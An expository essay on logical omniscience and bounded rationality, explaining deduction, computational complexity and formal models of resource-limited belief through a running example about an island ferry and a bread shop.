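# Logical Omniscience and Bounded Rationality in Artificial Agents: When Associations Can Stand In for Deduction

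## Deduction, association and the cost of thinking

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical consequence of what one believes, including every logical truth. The standard theories of knowledge and rational choice assume that agents have this property, but no real agent does. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of someone who knows the rules of chess but not whether White has a forced win. The same is true of a program that merely stores the rules. The study of how agents reason and choose under such limits is called bounded rationality, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. An agent is resource-bounded if its time, memory or computation is limited enough to affect what it can infer.

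Such agents still answer most everyday questions instantly, often by association, a learned step from one idea to another that isn't guaranteed to be correct. To judge what association saves and risks, we first need to understand deduction, which it stands in for.

### What follows from what

Take an island whose only shop gets its bread from the mainland by ferry. A program that answers visitors' questions has stored three statements, a statement being any sentence that is either true or false:

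1. If a gale is blowing, the ferry does not sail.
2. If the ferry does not sail, the shop has no fresh bread.
3. A gale is blowing.

This finite list is the program's knowledge base, which, despite its name, may contain false statements. The three statements involve three yes-or-no matters, called variables, which can combine in eight ways. A truth table lists all the combinations.

| Row | Gale? | Ferry sails? | Fresh bread? | False statements |
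|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | none |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 3 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 2 and 3 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 3 |

A statement is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every possible case where they are all true. Here only row 4 makes all three statements true, and in row 4 the shop has no fresh bread. So "the shop has no fresh bread" follows from the knowledge base, although nobody put it there. Without statement 3, the remaining statements are both true in rows 4, 5, 6 and 8. The shop has fresh bread in row 5, so the conclusion no longer follows, but the weaker statement "if a gale is blowing, the shop has no fresh bread" still does.

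The program can skip the table and use modus ponens, the rule that lets it conclude "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Statements 1 and 3 give "the ferry does not sail", and that result with statement 2 gives "the shop has no fresh bread". This is deduction, which means deriving a statement by rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

Rules with that property are sound, but some tempting rules lack it. For example, from "if a gale is blowing, the ferry does not sail" and "the ferry does not sail", one might conclude that a gale is blowing. On a windy island this will often be right, but it will be wrong if the ferry is cancelled on a calm day because its engine has failed.

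A set of rules is complete if it can derive every consequence. Modus ponens alone is sound but incomplete. "A gale is blowing or the school is shut" follows from statement 3, because an "or" statement is true whenever either half is true, but modus ponens can never derive it from this knowledge base. The textbook systems for propositional logic, the logic of statements built with "and", "or", "not" and "if", are sound and complete. Completeness guarantees that a derivation exists for each consequence, but it puts no useful limit on the derivation's length and doesn't give the agent a quick way to find it.

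### Why nobody can draw every conclusion

The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it. A logically omniscient agent believes the whole closure of its beliefs. Even for the ferry program, that closure is infinite. It includes "a gale is blowing or the school is shut", "a gale is blowing or the school is shut or the post is late", and so on.

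Most of this is redundant, so suppose the program sticks to its three variables and counts two statements as the same whenever they are true in the same rows. Eight rows allow $2^8 = 256$ different statements, and the 128 of them that are true in row 4 are the consequences. That number is manageable, but with ten variables there are 1,024 rows, and a knowledge base that leaves just one of them open has $2^{1023}$ different consequences, about $9 \times 10^{307}$, which is more than any memory could hold.

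Real systems store only their knowledge base and test a conclusion when someone asks about it. This helps a great deal, but even a single test can take too long. Each new variable doubles the truth table, so $n$ variables need $2^n$ rows. For $n = 100$ that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows. A machine that checks a billion rows a second would need some $4 \times 10^{13}$ years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

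The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made the same point in 1986 about consistency, or whether an agent's beliefs can all be true together. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an agent has only 140 independent beliefs. The truth table for these beliefs has about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ rows, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check it. Consistency and consequence are the same problem, because a conclusion follows from a knowledge base exactly when the knowledge base and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true.

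That last fact also offers a way to avoid the truth table, the crudest method. Programs called SAT (satisfiability) solvers look for a row that makes a given set of statements true. To test the conclusion about bread, a solver adds its denial, "the shop has fresh bread", to the three stored statements. By statement 3 there is a gale, so by statement 1 the ferry stays in port, and by statement 2 there is no bread. This contradicts the added denial, which proves the conclusion without trying any rows. In harder cases the solver has to guess a value, follow the effects, and back up when it meets a contradiction, but one contradiction can rule out billions of rows at once. Real solvers therefore usually do far better than $2^n$, and they often settle questions with many thousands of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow goes further in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP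 Problem* (2026), where he writes that advances in AI and computing already deliver most of the benefits people once expected only from a fast method for all such problems.

Aaronson describes an exception that the solvers of 2011 could not handle. If there are 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes, a person can easily see that some hole must hold at least two pigeons. Writing the problem as yes-or-no statements ("pigeon 1 is in hole 1", "pigeon 1 is in hole 2") gives a formula with about a million variables. The solvers would try one arrangement after another, taking an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid taking exponentially many steps on this problem.

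Complexity theory studies how quickly the resources needed to solve a problem must grow with its size in the worst case. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Testing whether a conclusion follows from premises in propositional logic is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" always has a quickly checkable proof (a truth-table row where the premises are true and the conclusion is false), and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs.

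Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, but nobody has ruled it out. It exists if and only if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The question was still open on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. As of June 2026, according to Computational Complexity, theorists could not prove even the much weaker claim that no method solves satisfiability in time $n^2$.

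The recent refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is also a reason for caution. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of statements can all be true, where each statement joins three variables or their negations by "or". It says that every method for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is a fixed constant above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, with a method, found by a Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an 18-page elementary refutation, which Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

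For an agent with a question to answer, this changes very little. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold. The savings also don't carry over to every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

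All of this concerns the simplest logic in use. For languages rich enough for ordinary mathematics, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure, however long it runs, can sort statements into those that can be proved in a given formal system, those that can be disproved and those that can be neither proved nor disproved. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel considered the more modest task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can always do this by checking every string up to that length. But there are about $2^n$ strings, and for $n = 1000$ the universe would run down before the search finished.

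The effort needed to answer a question also depends on how someone phrases it. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Checking whether 43 × 37 equals 1591 takes a moment, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Most people would need a good deal longer to find the prime factors of 1591, even though the answer is the same fact.

### The other way to an answer

A woman who has lived on the island for thirty winters hears the wind in the night and thinks there will be no bread tomorrow, without thinking about the ferry. Windy nights and empty shelves have gone together so often that the wind now brings empty shelves to mind. This learned link is an association.

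She and the program reach the same answer, but the program took two steps and she took one. That difference is trivial with three stored statements and very large when the derivation takes thousands of steps or the search could cover $2^{100}$ rows. The greater difference is that the program's conclusion must be true if its three statements are, while her association is supported only by its past record. Suppose the shop buys an oven and starts to bake its own bread. Someone deletes statement 2, and the program stops drawing the conclusion the same day. She may go on expecting empty shelves until she has seen fresh bread on enough windy mornings.

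Deduction is not always the safer guide, because sound rules pass errors in the premises along to the conclusion, just as they pass along truth. If the shop had its oven for years before anyone corrected the program, the program would have been wrong on every windy morning, while the woman, who buys her bread there, would have been right.

An association can spare an agent a derivation that it could have carried out with more thinking, and it can also give an answer that the agent could not have derived at all. For example, a visitor who has never heard of the ferry may notice, after a fortnight of bad weather, that wind at night means no bread, and plan his breakfast accordingly. He could not have deduced this however long he thought, because he doesn't know statements 1 and 2.

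Both uses raise the question of whether an association may stand in for a derivation that takes too much effort or is unavailable. This is partly a factual question about how often the association gives the right answer, and partly a question about whether an agent that relies on it is reasoning well or has only been lucky so far. Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues (2016) posed the question in this form for artificial agents in a two-page conference paper, *Substantive irrationality in cognitive systems*. They proposed that when a logical inference takes too much effort, or requires more knowledge than the agent has, the agent might replace parts of its reasoning with less demanding associations.

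## Logical omniscience: what it demands and why the standard models imply it

In the standard theories, an agent already believes everything it could deduce, so it never has to choose between deducing an answer and reaching it by association. This follows from a simple definition of knowledge, not from an assumption about how clever agents are. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the definition in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and most logicians of knowledge have used it since.

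### What is true in every case still open

On Hintikka's account, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every case the agent cannot rule out. Suppose a visitor to the island has read only the ferry company's notice, "if a gale is blowing, the ferry does not sail". She can rule out rows 1 and 2 of the truth table, where there is a gale and the ferry sails. If she then hears the gale, only rows 3 and 4 are left. The ferry stays in port in both, so she knows it isn't sailing. The shop has fresh bread in row 3 and none in row 4, so she doesn't know whether there is bread.

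Logicians call these cases possible worlds, though a world can be as small as a row of a truth table. Hintikka once put the grand name down to "intellectual megalomania", as *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* recounts. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the formal version. Let $W$ be the set of all worlds and $W'$ the worlds that the agent considers possible. Then

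$$K\varphi \text{ is true if and only if } \varphi \text{ is true at every world in } W',$$

where $K\varphi$ means "the agent knows $\varphi$". If the actual world is always in $W'$, the agent can know only truths. Without that condition the same definition describes belief, which can be false.

Omniscience now takes five lines to derive. Suppose an agent knows some premises, and a conclusion $C$ follows from them.

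1. By the definition of knowledge, each premise is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.
2. So in any one of those worlds, all the premises are true together.
3. By the definition of logical consequence, $C$ is true in every possible case where the premises are all true, and each of those worlds is a possible case.
4. So $C$ is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.
5. By the definition of knowledge, the agent knows $C$.

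This holds regardless of how anyone would derive $C$ from the premises, whether in one step or a thousand pages. On this definition, a world is ruled out if it conflicts with the agent's information, even if the agent hasn't noticed the conflict.

Contradictions cause a further problem. If someone tells the ferry program that the ferry is sailing, while it still believes that there is a gale and that gales stop the ferry, no row is left. Every statement is then true in all the remaining rows, because there is no row in which it is false, so the program believes everything, including both that there is bread and that there is no bread. Some versions of the theory avoid this by requiring at least one world in $W'$, but then the agent can never hold inconsistent beliefs. This assumes away the consistency check that Cherniak showed to require so much computation.

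In *On Logical Omniscience*, Dubucs (1993) describes the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: there is a logical truth the agent doesn't believe, the agent believes whatever is true in every world open to it, and every world open to it is really possible. Anyone who accepts that real agents miss logical truths has to give up one of the other two claims, as most formal repairs do.

### Four demands under one name

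"Logical omniscience" covers several demands of different strengths.

| Demand | What it requires | An agent that meets it without being fully omniscient |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing all logical truths | The agent knows every statement that is true in all possible cases | One that knows every logical truth and the three ferry statements, and nothing else |
| Closure under known implication | If it knows A and knows "if A, then B", it knows B | One that applies modus ponens to its knowledge base and uses no other rule |
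| Treating equivalent sentences alike | If A and B are true in exactly the same cases, it knows both or neither | One that knows each ferry statement in any wording but never combines them |
| Closure under all consequence | It knows everything that follows from what it knows | None, since this is full omniscience |

Closure under all consequence implies the other three. Knowing all logical truths and closure under known implication together imply closure under all consequence. Suppose three statements entail that the shop has no fresh bread. Then "if statement 1 is true, then if statement 2 is true, then if statement 3 is true, the shop has no fresh bread" is a logical truth. An agent that knows this and the three statements can reach the conclusion with three uses of modus ponens. The same argument works for any finite list of premises.

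An agent can also meet some of these demands while failing others. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes neighbourhood semantics, a kind of model in which an agent has a separate set of worlds for each piece of information. In the "loose" version, the agent believes whatever follows from any single piece but cannot combine pieces. It therefore believes every logical truth, however long the shortest proof, but if it has "a gale is blowing" and "if a gale is blowing, the ferry does not sail" as separate pieces, it does not conclude that the ferry does not sail. In the "strict" version, the agent believes only the pieces themselves, however they are worded. Even this is too much for a real agent, because all logical truths are true in the same worlds, so an agent that believes one of them believes them all.

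An agent can also fail to treat equivalent sentences alike for reasons unrelated to computing power. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example of Stalnaker's about William III, who became king of England in 1689. William knew that England could avoid a war with France. That is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France", because the added part is true in every case. But William had no concept of nuclear war, and more time to think would not have given him one.

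### The same demand on degrees of belief

Most theories of rational choice use degrees of belief, and modeling these as probabilities also implies omniscience. A probability model divides a total weight of 1 among the rows of a truth table, and the probability of a statement is the combined weight of the rows where it is true. A logical truth is true in every row, so its probability is 1. If B follows from A, every row that makes A true also makes B true, so B is never less probable than A.

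The usual argument for obeying these rules is about betting. Garber (1983) explains in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that degrees of belief are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose in every possible state of the world. Someone who is only 90% sure of a logical truth should be willing to sell, for 90p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is true, and would then lose 10p whatever happens.

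A Bayesian agent keeps its degrees of belief coherent and, when it learns some evidence $E$, usually updates each hypothesis $H$ to its probability given $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

If $P(E)$ is already 1, then $H$ has no probability outside $E$, so $P(H \text{ and } E) = P(H)$ and updating on $E$ leaves the probability of $H$ unchanged. Mathematical truths hold in every possible state of the world, so a coherent agent gives them all probability 1 from the start and can learn nothing from a calculation.

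To see how strange this is, suppose the island's shopkeeper has ordered 43 boxes of 47 rolls for a fair that needs 2,000 rolls. She hasn't multiplied the numbers. She knows only from a rough 40 × 50 that it will be close, so she thinks it equally likely that she has enough and that she doesn't. An extra box would cover any shortfall and costs £12, while running short would cost her £60. If she doesn't multiply, she should buy the box for £12, because going without it has an expected cost of £30. If she plans to multiply first, there is a 50% chance that she will find she needs the box and pay £12. Otherwise she will pay nothing, so her expected cost is £6. The multiplication is therefore worth £6 to her, and she should do it. The answer is 2,021, so she doesn't need the box and saves £12.

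A coherent agent that knows there are 43 boxes of 47 rolls is already certain that there are enough rolls. It pays nothing whether or not it multiplies, so the calculation is worth £0, and the agent should not multiply if doing so takes any effort.

Ian Hacking and Leonard Savage both discussed this problem for decision theory in 1967. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a more dramatic case. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson could read the answer, with a tiny bit of effort, on a note Moriarty has left. Obviously he may read it, but on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so the effort would gain him nothing and looking would be irrational.

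### The argument against omniscient agents

Critics objected early. Héctor-Neri Castañeda complained in 1964, in a largely positive review of Hintikka's book, that its notions of knowledge and belief were much too strong. Their case can be set out as an argument:

1. Real agents spend time and effort on computing.
2. Computing changes what they can act on.
3. An omniscient agent has no use for computing.
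4. So a theory on which all agents are omniscient leaves out something that matters to how real agents think and act.

In a 1991 passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, Robert Stalnaker wrote that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". He could not see the purpose of a logic of knowledge that ignored activities so essential to rationality. Aaronson takes from Stalnaker the further point that omniscience leaves no room for thinking about facts one already knows, and so none for most of philosophy.

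It is hard to deny that real agents compute and benefit from it, and it follows from the definitions that computing is useless to an omniscient agent. The argument is weakest at its last step, which is where most defences of omniscience start. Every model leaves things out, and whether an omission matters depends on what the model is for.

### Is it an ideal to approximate?

Perhaps the theory describes a perfect reasoner whom others should try to resemble. Dubucs accepts omniscience in a theory of how one ought to believe, but rejects it as a description of real information processors.

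However, an imperfect agent can do very badly by copying a perfect one. A perfect reasoner in Watson's place would not bother to look at the note. If Watson doesn't look either, he has to guess, and the bomb will probably go off. Elga and Rayo argue that even someone who thinks full rationality requires omniscience should admit that it is reasonable for Watson, given his limits, to look at the note.

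Garber considers a more careful version, on which an agent should be as coherent as it can, given the logical truths it has discovered so far. This gives far too little guidance. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis $h$ a probability of 0.4, and $h$ together with some evidence $e$ a probability of 0.3. She then discovers that $h$ logically entails $e$, so the two probabilities must be equal. She could restore coherence by lowering the first to 0.3, raising the second to 0.4, or raising both to 0.5. The discovery would count against $h$ in the first case, make no difference to it in the second, and support it in the third.

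Nor does it help to ask only that agents respect obvious entailments, so that nobody is more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo show that this brings back much of what it was meant to avoid. Take a long proof in which each statement $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ obviously entails the next. An agent that is never less confident of a conclusion than of the statement that obviously entails it must have

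$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n),$$

where $q$ is its degree of belief. So it is at least as confident of $A_n$ as of $A_1$, even if nobody could see the connection without the proof. Their own solution is to give an agent several sets of degrees of belief, each for use in different circumstances.

It is also unclear why the ideal should include all mathematical facts but no others. As Garber remarks, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

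### Does it describe only implicit belief?

Hintikka mentioned, but did not favour, another reading of his theory, on which $K\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ follows from what the agent knows. Hector Levesque took up this idea in 1984 and distinguished explicit beliefs, which the agent holds ready for use, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones.

Omniscience about implicit belief is true by definition, and the notion of implicit belief gives a useful standard for checking a program's answers. An answer that isn't among the program's implicit beliefs has no support in its knowledge base, however the program produced it. But the shopkeeper does not use her implicit beliefs to decide whether to buy the extra box. If she did, she would already have decided correctly. So even if this defence of the standard theory succeeds, we need a separate theory to explain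 what she does or to advise her on whether to multiply. That theory must cover which beliefs are explicit and how much effort it takes to make more of them explicit.

Wolfgang Schwarz says that the Bayesian version treats everything as instantly accessible. He would like a more realistic model that drops this assumption without depending on the details of how a particular mind stores information, but he isn't sure that this is possible.

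### Do people only misunderstand the notation?

A bolder defence is that people are omniscient and only seem not to be because they misunderstand words and symbols. Dubucs discusses someone who writes $12^3 + 1^3 = 1728$, when the right answer is 1729. On the possible-worlds account, nobody can believe a mathematical falsehood, so this person must be using "1728" as a name for 1729. According to this defence, she knows all of mathematics and is mistaken only about notation.

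Dubucs objects that this turns mathematical truths into facts about notation, which could have been different. It also implies the wrong remedy for mistakes, since someone who has made an ordinary slip in adding needs to redo the sum rather than learn what the digits mean.

### Is it a harmless simplification?

Assuming omniscience is sometimes a reasonable simplification, like ignoring friction in physics when it makes little difference. The ferry example has only eight rows, so any computer can draw all the conclusions that matter. Halpern and Pucella agree that omniscience is not a problem for every application.

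Logical omniscience is a serious problem in cryptography, though. Much encryption depends on a public number whose prime factors are secret. Those factors follow logically from the number, so a model in which eavesdroppers are logically omniscient would treat them as knowing the factors and count every such system as broken. Halpern and Pucella also mention game theory, where we might want to predict what players will do when an equilibrium is too hard to compute. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to switch.

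Garber argues that omniscience also harms the theory of how people learn from observation, which is what Bayesians mostly want to explain. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Since the fact was already certain, a Bayesian update on it could not have raised the theory's probability, for the same reason that the multiplication could not teach a coherent shopkeeper anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour had used cases like this as an objection to the Bayesian account of science. Garber thinks Einstein became more confident because he discovered the logical connection between the theory and the old fact, a connection that an omniscient agent would have seen as soon as it thought of the theory.

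Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that solutions like Garber's cannot work and that classical Bayesianism can handle old evidence straightforwardly. If he is right, the Mercury case is no longer an argument against omniscience. The shopkeeper and eavesdropper cases would still be, because in them the agent lacks the result of the calculation.

### Measuring omniscience by the cost of computing

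Aaronson suggests asking what an agent knows how to compute. On this approach, whether someone knows the prime factors of 1591 depends on whether she has a method that answers such questions in a reasonable time. That explains why she can know what 43 × 37 is without knowing the factors of 1591. There is a fast method for multiplying numbers of any size, but nobody has published one for factoring them on an ordinary computer, and such a method may not exist.

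Aaronson uses a set of rules that Alan Cobham devised in 1965 to answer the worry that an agent able to combine any two efficient computations efficiently might end up able to compute everything. The rules start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and let the agent pair two efficient methods or feed the result of one into the other. The agent may also repeat a step if the result never gets longer than the input and the number of repetitions is at most about the number of binary digits in some number it can already produce. One of the starting operations turns an $n$-digit number into one with about $n^2$ digits, which allows longer computations, but the rules leave out raising one number to the power of another because the answer could have too many digits to write down.

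The abilities an agent can build from these rules are exactly the functions a computer can calculate in polynomial time, which is complexity theory's standard for fast computation. An agent with every ability that follows from the rules would therefore still be unable to do most things. For example, it could not play perfect chess on boards of every size, because mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can.

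Aaronson raises several objections himself. An agent that has every polynomial-time ability seems unable to learn a new algorithm. He replies that it might have an ability without realising it, though this leaves its knowledge of algorithms unexplained. It is also unclear which family of questions a single question belongs to. For a person, "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a hard family if that family covers all large numbers, and to a trivial one if it covers only large numbers ending in 0. He concludes that it matters whether the agent notices the 0.

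The most worrying objection is that Cobham's rules count perfect play on an ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard as something the agent can do, because the number of steps it would take, roughly $10^{60}$, is fixed. Aaronson replies that such absurd constants rarely matter in practice. They sometimes do, as with OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm. He thinks complexity theory solves a limiting case of the omniscience problem, where questions can grow without bound, but hasn't come close to solving the whole problem.

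In 2006, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for logical omniscience based on the length of proofs. Take any valid assertion of the form "the agent knows F" in a logic of knowledge. The agent is not omniscient, on their test, if F always has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of the length of that assertion. The usual logics in Hintikka's style fail, given standard assumptions in complexity theory, because "the agent knows F" is barely longer than F, while the shortest proof of F may be vastly longer. In the logics that Artemov and Kuznets prefer, the assertion is "t is a justification for F", where t spells out the reasons. If F has only long proofs, t must also be long, so the assertion grows with the proof and the agent passes. In 2009 they made the test stricter by also requiring that the proof can be found from the assertion in polynomial time, and their logics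 still pass. The test does not count the time the agent needs to find t, which may be very long.

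## Models of agents that do not see every consequence

The ferry program's three statements are a convenient test for models of limited agents. Let $p$ stand for "a gale is blowing", $q$ for "the ferry does not sail" and $r$ for "the shop has no fresh bread". The agent believes $p$, $p \to q$ (if $p$, then $q$) and $q \to r$, and it may or may not have noticed $r$. Under Hintikka's definition, it must believe $r$, because $r$ is true in row 4 of the truth table, the only row consistent with its beliefs.

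### Four ways to miss a conclusion

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of changing the definition.

| Approach | The agent believes a statement if | How it can miss $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Listing sentences | the statement is on the agent's list | The list contains $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$, but not $r$ |
| Awareness | the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | $r$ is true in row 4, but the agent isn't aware of it |
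| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "yes" when given the statement | The algorithm answers "?" |
| Impossible worlds | the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, including worlds that break the laws of logic | In one of those worlds the three beliefs are true and $r$ is not |

The list can be arbitrary, or it can be generated by rules. In 1986 Kurt Konolige defined it as everything the agent can derive from some starting sentences using a fixed set of sound but possibly incomplete rules. The list then includes $q$ and $r$ if modus ponens is among the rules, but not if the agent has no rules.

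Awareness works best for an agent that lacks a concept, as William III lacked the concept of nuclear war. Economists usually assume that such an agent is unaware of exactly those sentences that contain the missing concept. That version cannot explain how our agent misses $r$, because the agent believes $q \to r$ and so must be aware of everything in that sentence, including $r$. To make the agent unaware of $r$ alone, we have to choose one by one which sentences it is aware of.

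An algorithm can answer "yes", "no" or "?". It is sound if it answers "yes" only when a statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only when the statement is false in at least one of them.

In an impossible world, the modeller stipulates which sentences are true, whereas in a row of a truth table the values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ settle the truth of every longer sentence built from them. So $p$ and $p \to q$ can both be true in an impossible world without $q$ being true.

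### When the choice matters

The four approaches are equally powerful in the sense that, for any finite list of sentences, each has a model in which the agent believes exactly those sentences. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers a single world where the listed sentences are true and no others are. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds it considers possible, so the awareness list alone determines what it believes.

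Halpern and Pucella show that this equivalence fails if the agent has to consider at least one genuinely possible world. In the awareness and impossible-worlds models, everything the agent believes must then be true in that world, so its beliefs must be consistent. Neither model can describe an agent that believes $p$, $p \to q$, $q \to r$ and "not $r$", but a model that lists the agent's beliefs or uses an algorithm to determine them can.

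Adding probability widens the difference between impossible-worlds models and awareness models. Suppose an agent puts half of its probability on row 4 and half on an impossible world where its three beliefs are true but neither $r$ nor "not $r$" is. It is then certain of the three beliefs, but it gives $r$ a probability of one half and "not $r$" a probability of zero, so the two don't add up to 1. In impossible-worlds models, the only law of probability that still holds for every sentence is that its probability lies between 0 and 1. In an awareness model, all the usual laws hold. The agent can fail to know $r$, but $r$ still has probability 1. So an impossible-worlds model can describe the shopkeeper who thought it equally likely that 43 boxes of 47 rolls would and would not be enough, but an awareness model cannot.

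In practice, the best model depends on why the agent is ignorant. If we know how it computes, we can write down its algorithm. Security researchers often assume an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys she already has, but cannot break the encryption in any other way. An algorithm can use those rules to search for a derivation of a given message. If the sender only wants to estimate the chance that the eavesdropper has read a message, no matter how she did it, an awareness model or a list is simpler.

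Someone who wonders whether a large number is prime considers two worlds, one where it is prime and one where it is composite, and one of these is impossible. Halpern and Pucella suggest building such worlds from an incomplete description. For $k$ numbers, there are $2^k$ ways to label each one prime or composite, and all but one are impossible. A quick test rules out labellings with obvious mistakes, such as calling 3 composite, and more computation rules out others.

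These models set no minimum standard of reasoning. A model that lets the agent miss $r$ may also let it miss $q$, or everything else. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, points out that an algorithm that never returns "yes" still counts as sound. The standard algorithmic model also sets no time limit, so a baseball outfielder would count as knowing where the ball will land even if he needed three hours to work it out.

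### Limits on case splits and on nesting

One way to set both a minimum and a maximum is to limit the parts of deduction that take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies a logic that limits case splits. Splitting cases means supposing each possible value of something in turn and seeing what follows.

At level 0 the agent uses facts it already has to cross out parts of "or" statements, a method called unit propagation, and makes no splits. Since $p \to q$ means the same as "not $p$, or $q$", the agent can use $p$ to cross out "not $p$", which leaves $q$. In the same way, it gets $r$ from $q$ and $q \to r$. So our agent believes $r$ at level 0, and would even if the chain had a thousand links.

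Chen and colleagues give an example that needs one split. Sally's father is either Frank or Fred. If he is Frank, Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, Fred is rich. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich, but the agent has no plain fact it can use to start ruling out alternatives. It has to suppose that the father is Frank, then that he is Fred, and notice that one of the two men is rich either way. Because this takes one split, the agent believes the conclusion at level 1. Each further level allows one more split, and at a high enough level the agent believes every consequence.

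For a fixed level $k$, the method takes time proportional to at most $2^k m^{k+3}$, where $m$ is the combined length of the knowledge base and the question. This bound is polynomial in $m$ but rises steeply with $k$. For $m = 100$, it is a million at level 0 and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ at level 5.

If the level is part of the input and the number of things to split on has no fixed limit, deciding what a limited agent believes becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Unlimited deduction in this setting is in coNP, so a limited agent's beliefs are probably harder to decide than an unlimited agent's.

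This result arises because an agent with few splits has to choose them well. Suppose the shop sells out in winter whether or not there is a gale, and in summer whether or not day trippers come. It therefore always sells out. A program that stores each of the four cases as a separate rule can prove this with two splits if it splits first on the season and then on whichever question matters in that season. If it splits on the gale and then on the season, it can't prove that the shop sells out in summer. In a large problem, finding the right order can be very hard.

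The hope is that small levels will be enough for everyday problems. Chen and colleagues report that Schwering's experiments confirmed this for Sudoku and Minesweeper.

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how far an agent can nest knowledge about knowledge. "The ferry is not sailing" has depth 0, "the shopkeeper knows that the ferry is not sailing" has depth 1, and each further "knows that" adds one. Each agent also has a depth, and it can know a statement only if its depth is at least as great as the statement's.

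Arthaud and Rinard's main example is the muddy children puzzle. A father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. The father then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if she is muddy. If two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy face and thinks, "If I were clean, she would have seen no mud and said yes the first time." When the other child says no, she knows she is muddy too. With $k$ muddy children who reason perfectly, everyone says no $k - 1$ times, and then the muddy ones say yes. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle only if her depth is at least $k - 1$ and she knows that it is.

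Depth limits make no difference to the test case, because $p$, $q$ and $r$ aren't about anyone's knowledge and the logic keeps closure under known implication. Even an agent of depth 0 that knows the three statements also knows $r$.

### Charging for each step

A more direct approach is to make each inference use up some of the agent's resources. In *The effort of reasoning*, Smets and Solaki specify how much each rule requires of resources such as time and memory. An agent can apply a rule only if it has the rule and enough resources left.

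Suppose each use of modus ponens uses 2 units of time and 2 of memory, and the agent has 5 units of time and 7 of memory. After deriving $q$, it has 3 units of time and 5 of memory left. It then derives $r$, which leaves 1 unit of time and 3 of memory. If it had started with only 3 units of time, it would have stopped at $q$.

The model also tracks how the agent's ignorance shrinks as it reasons. At first, the agent may consider an impossible world where $p$ and $p \to q$ are true but $q$ is not. When the agent applies modus ponens, it replaces that world with one where $q$ is also true. If the original world also contained "not $q$", the agent drops it instead, because even a minimally rational agent can recognise an outright contradiction.

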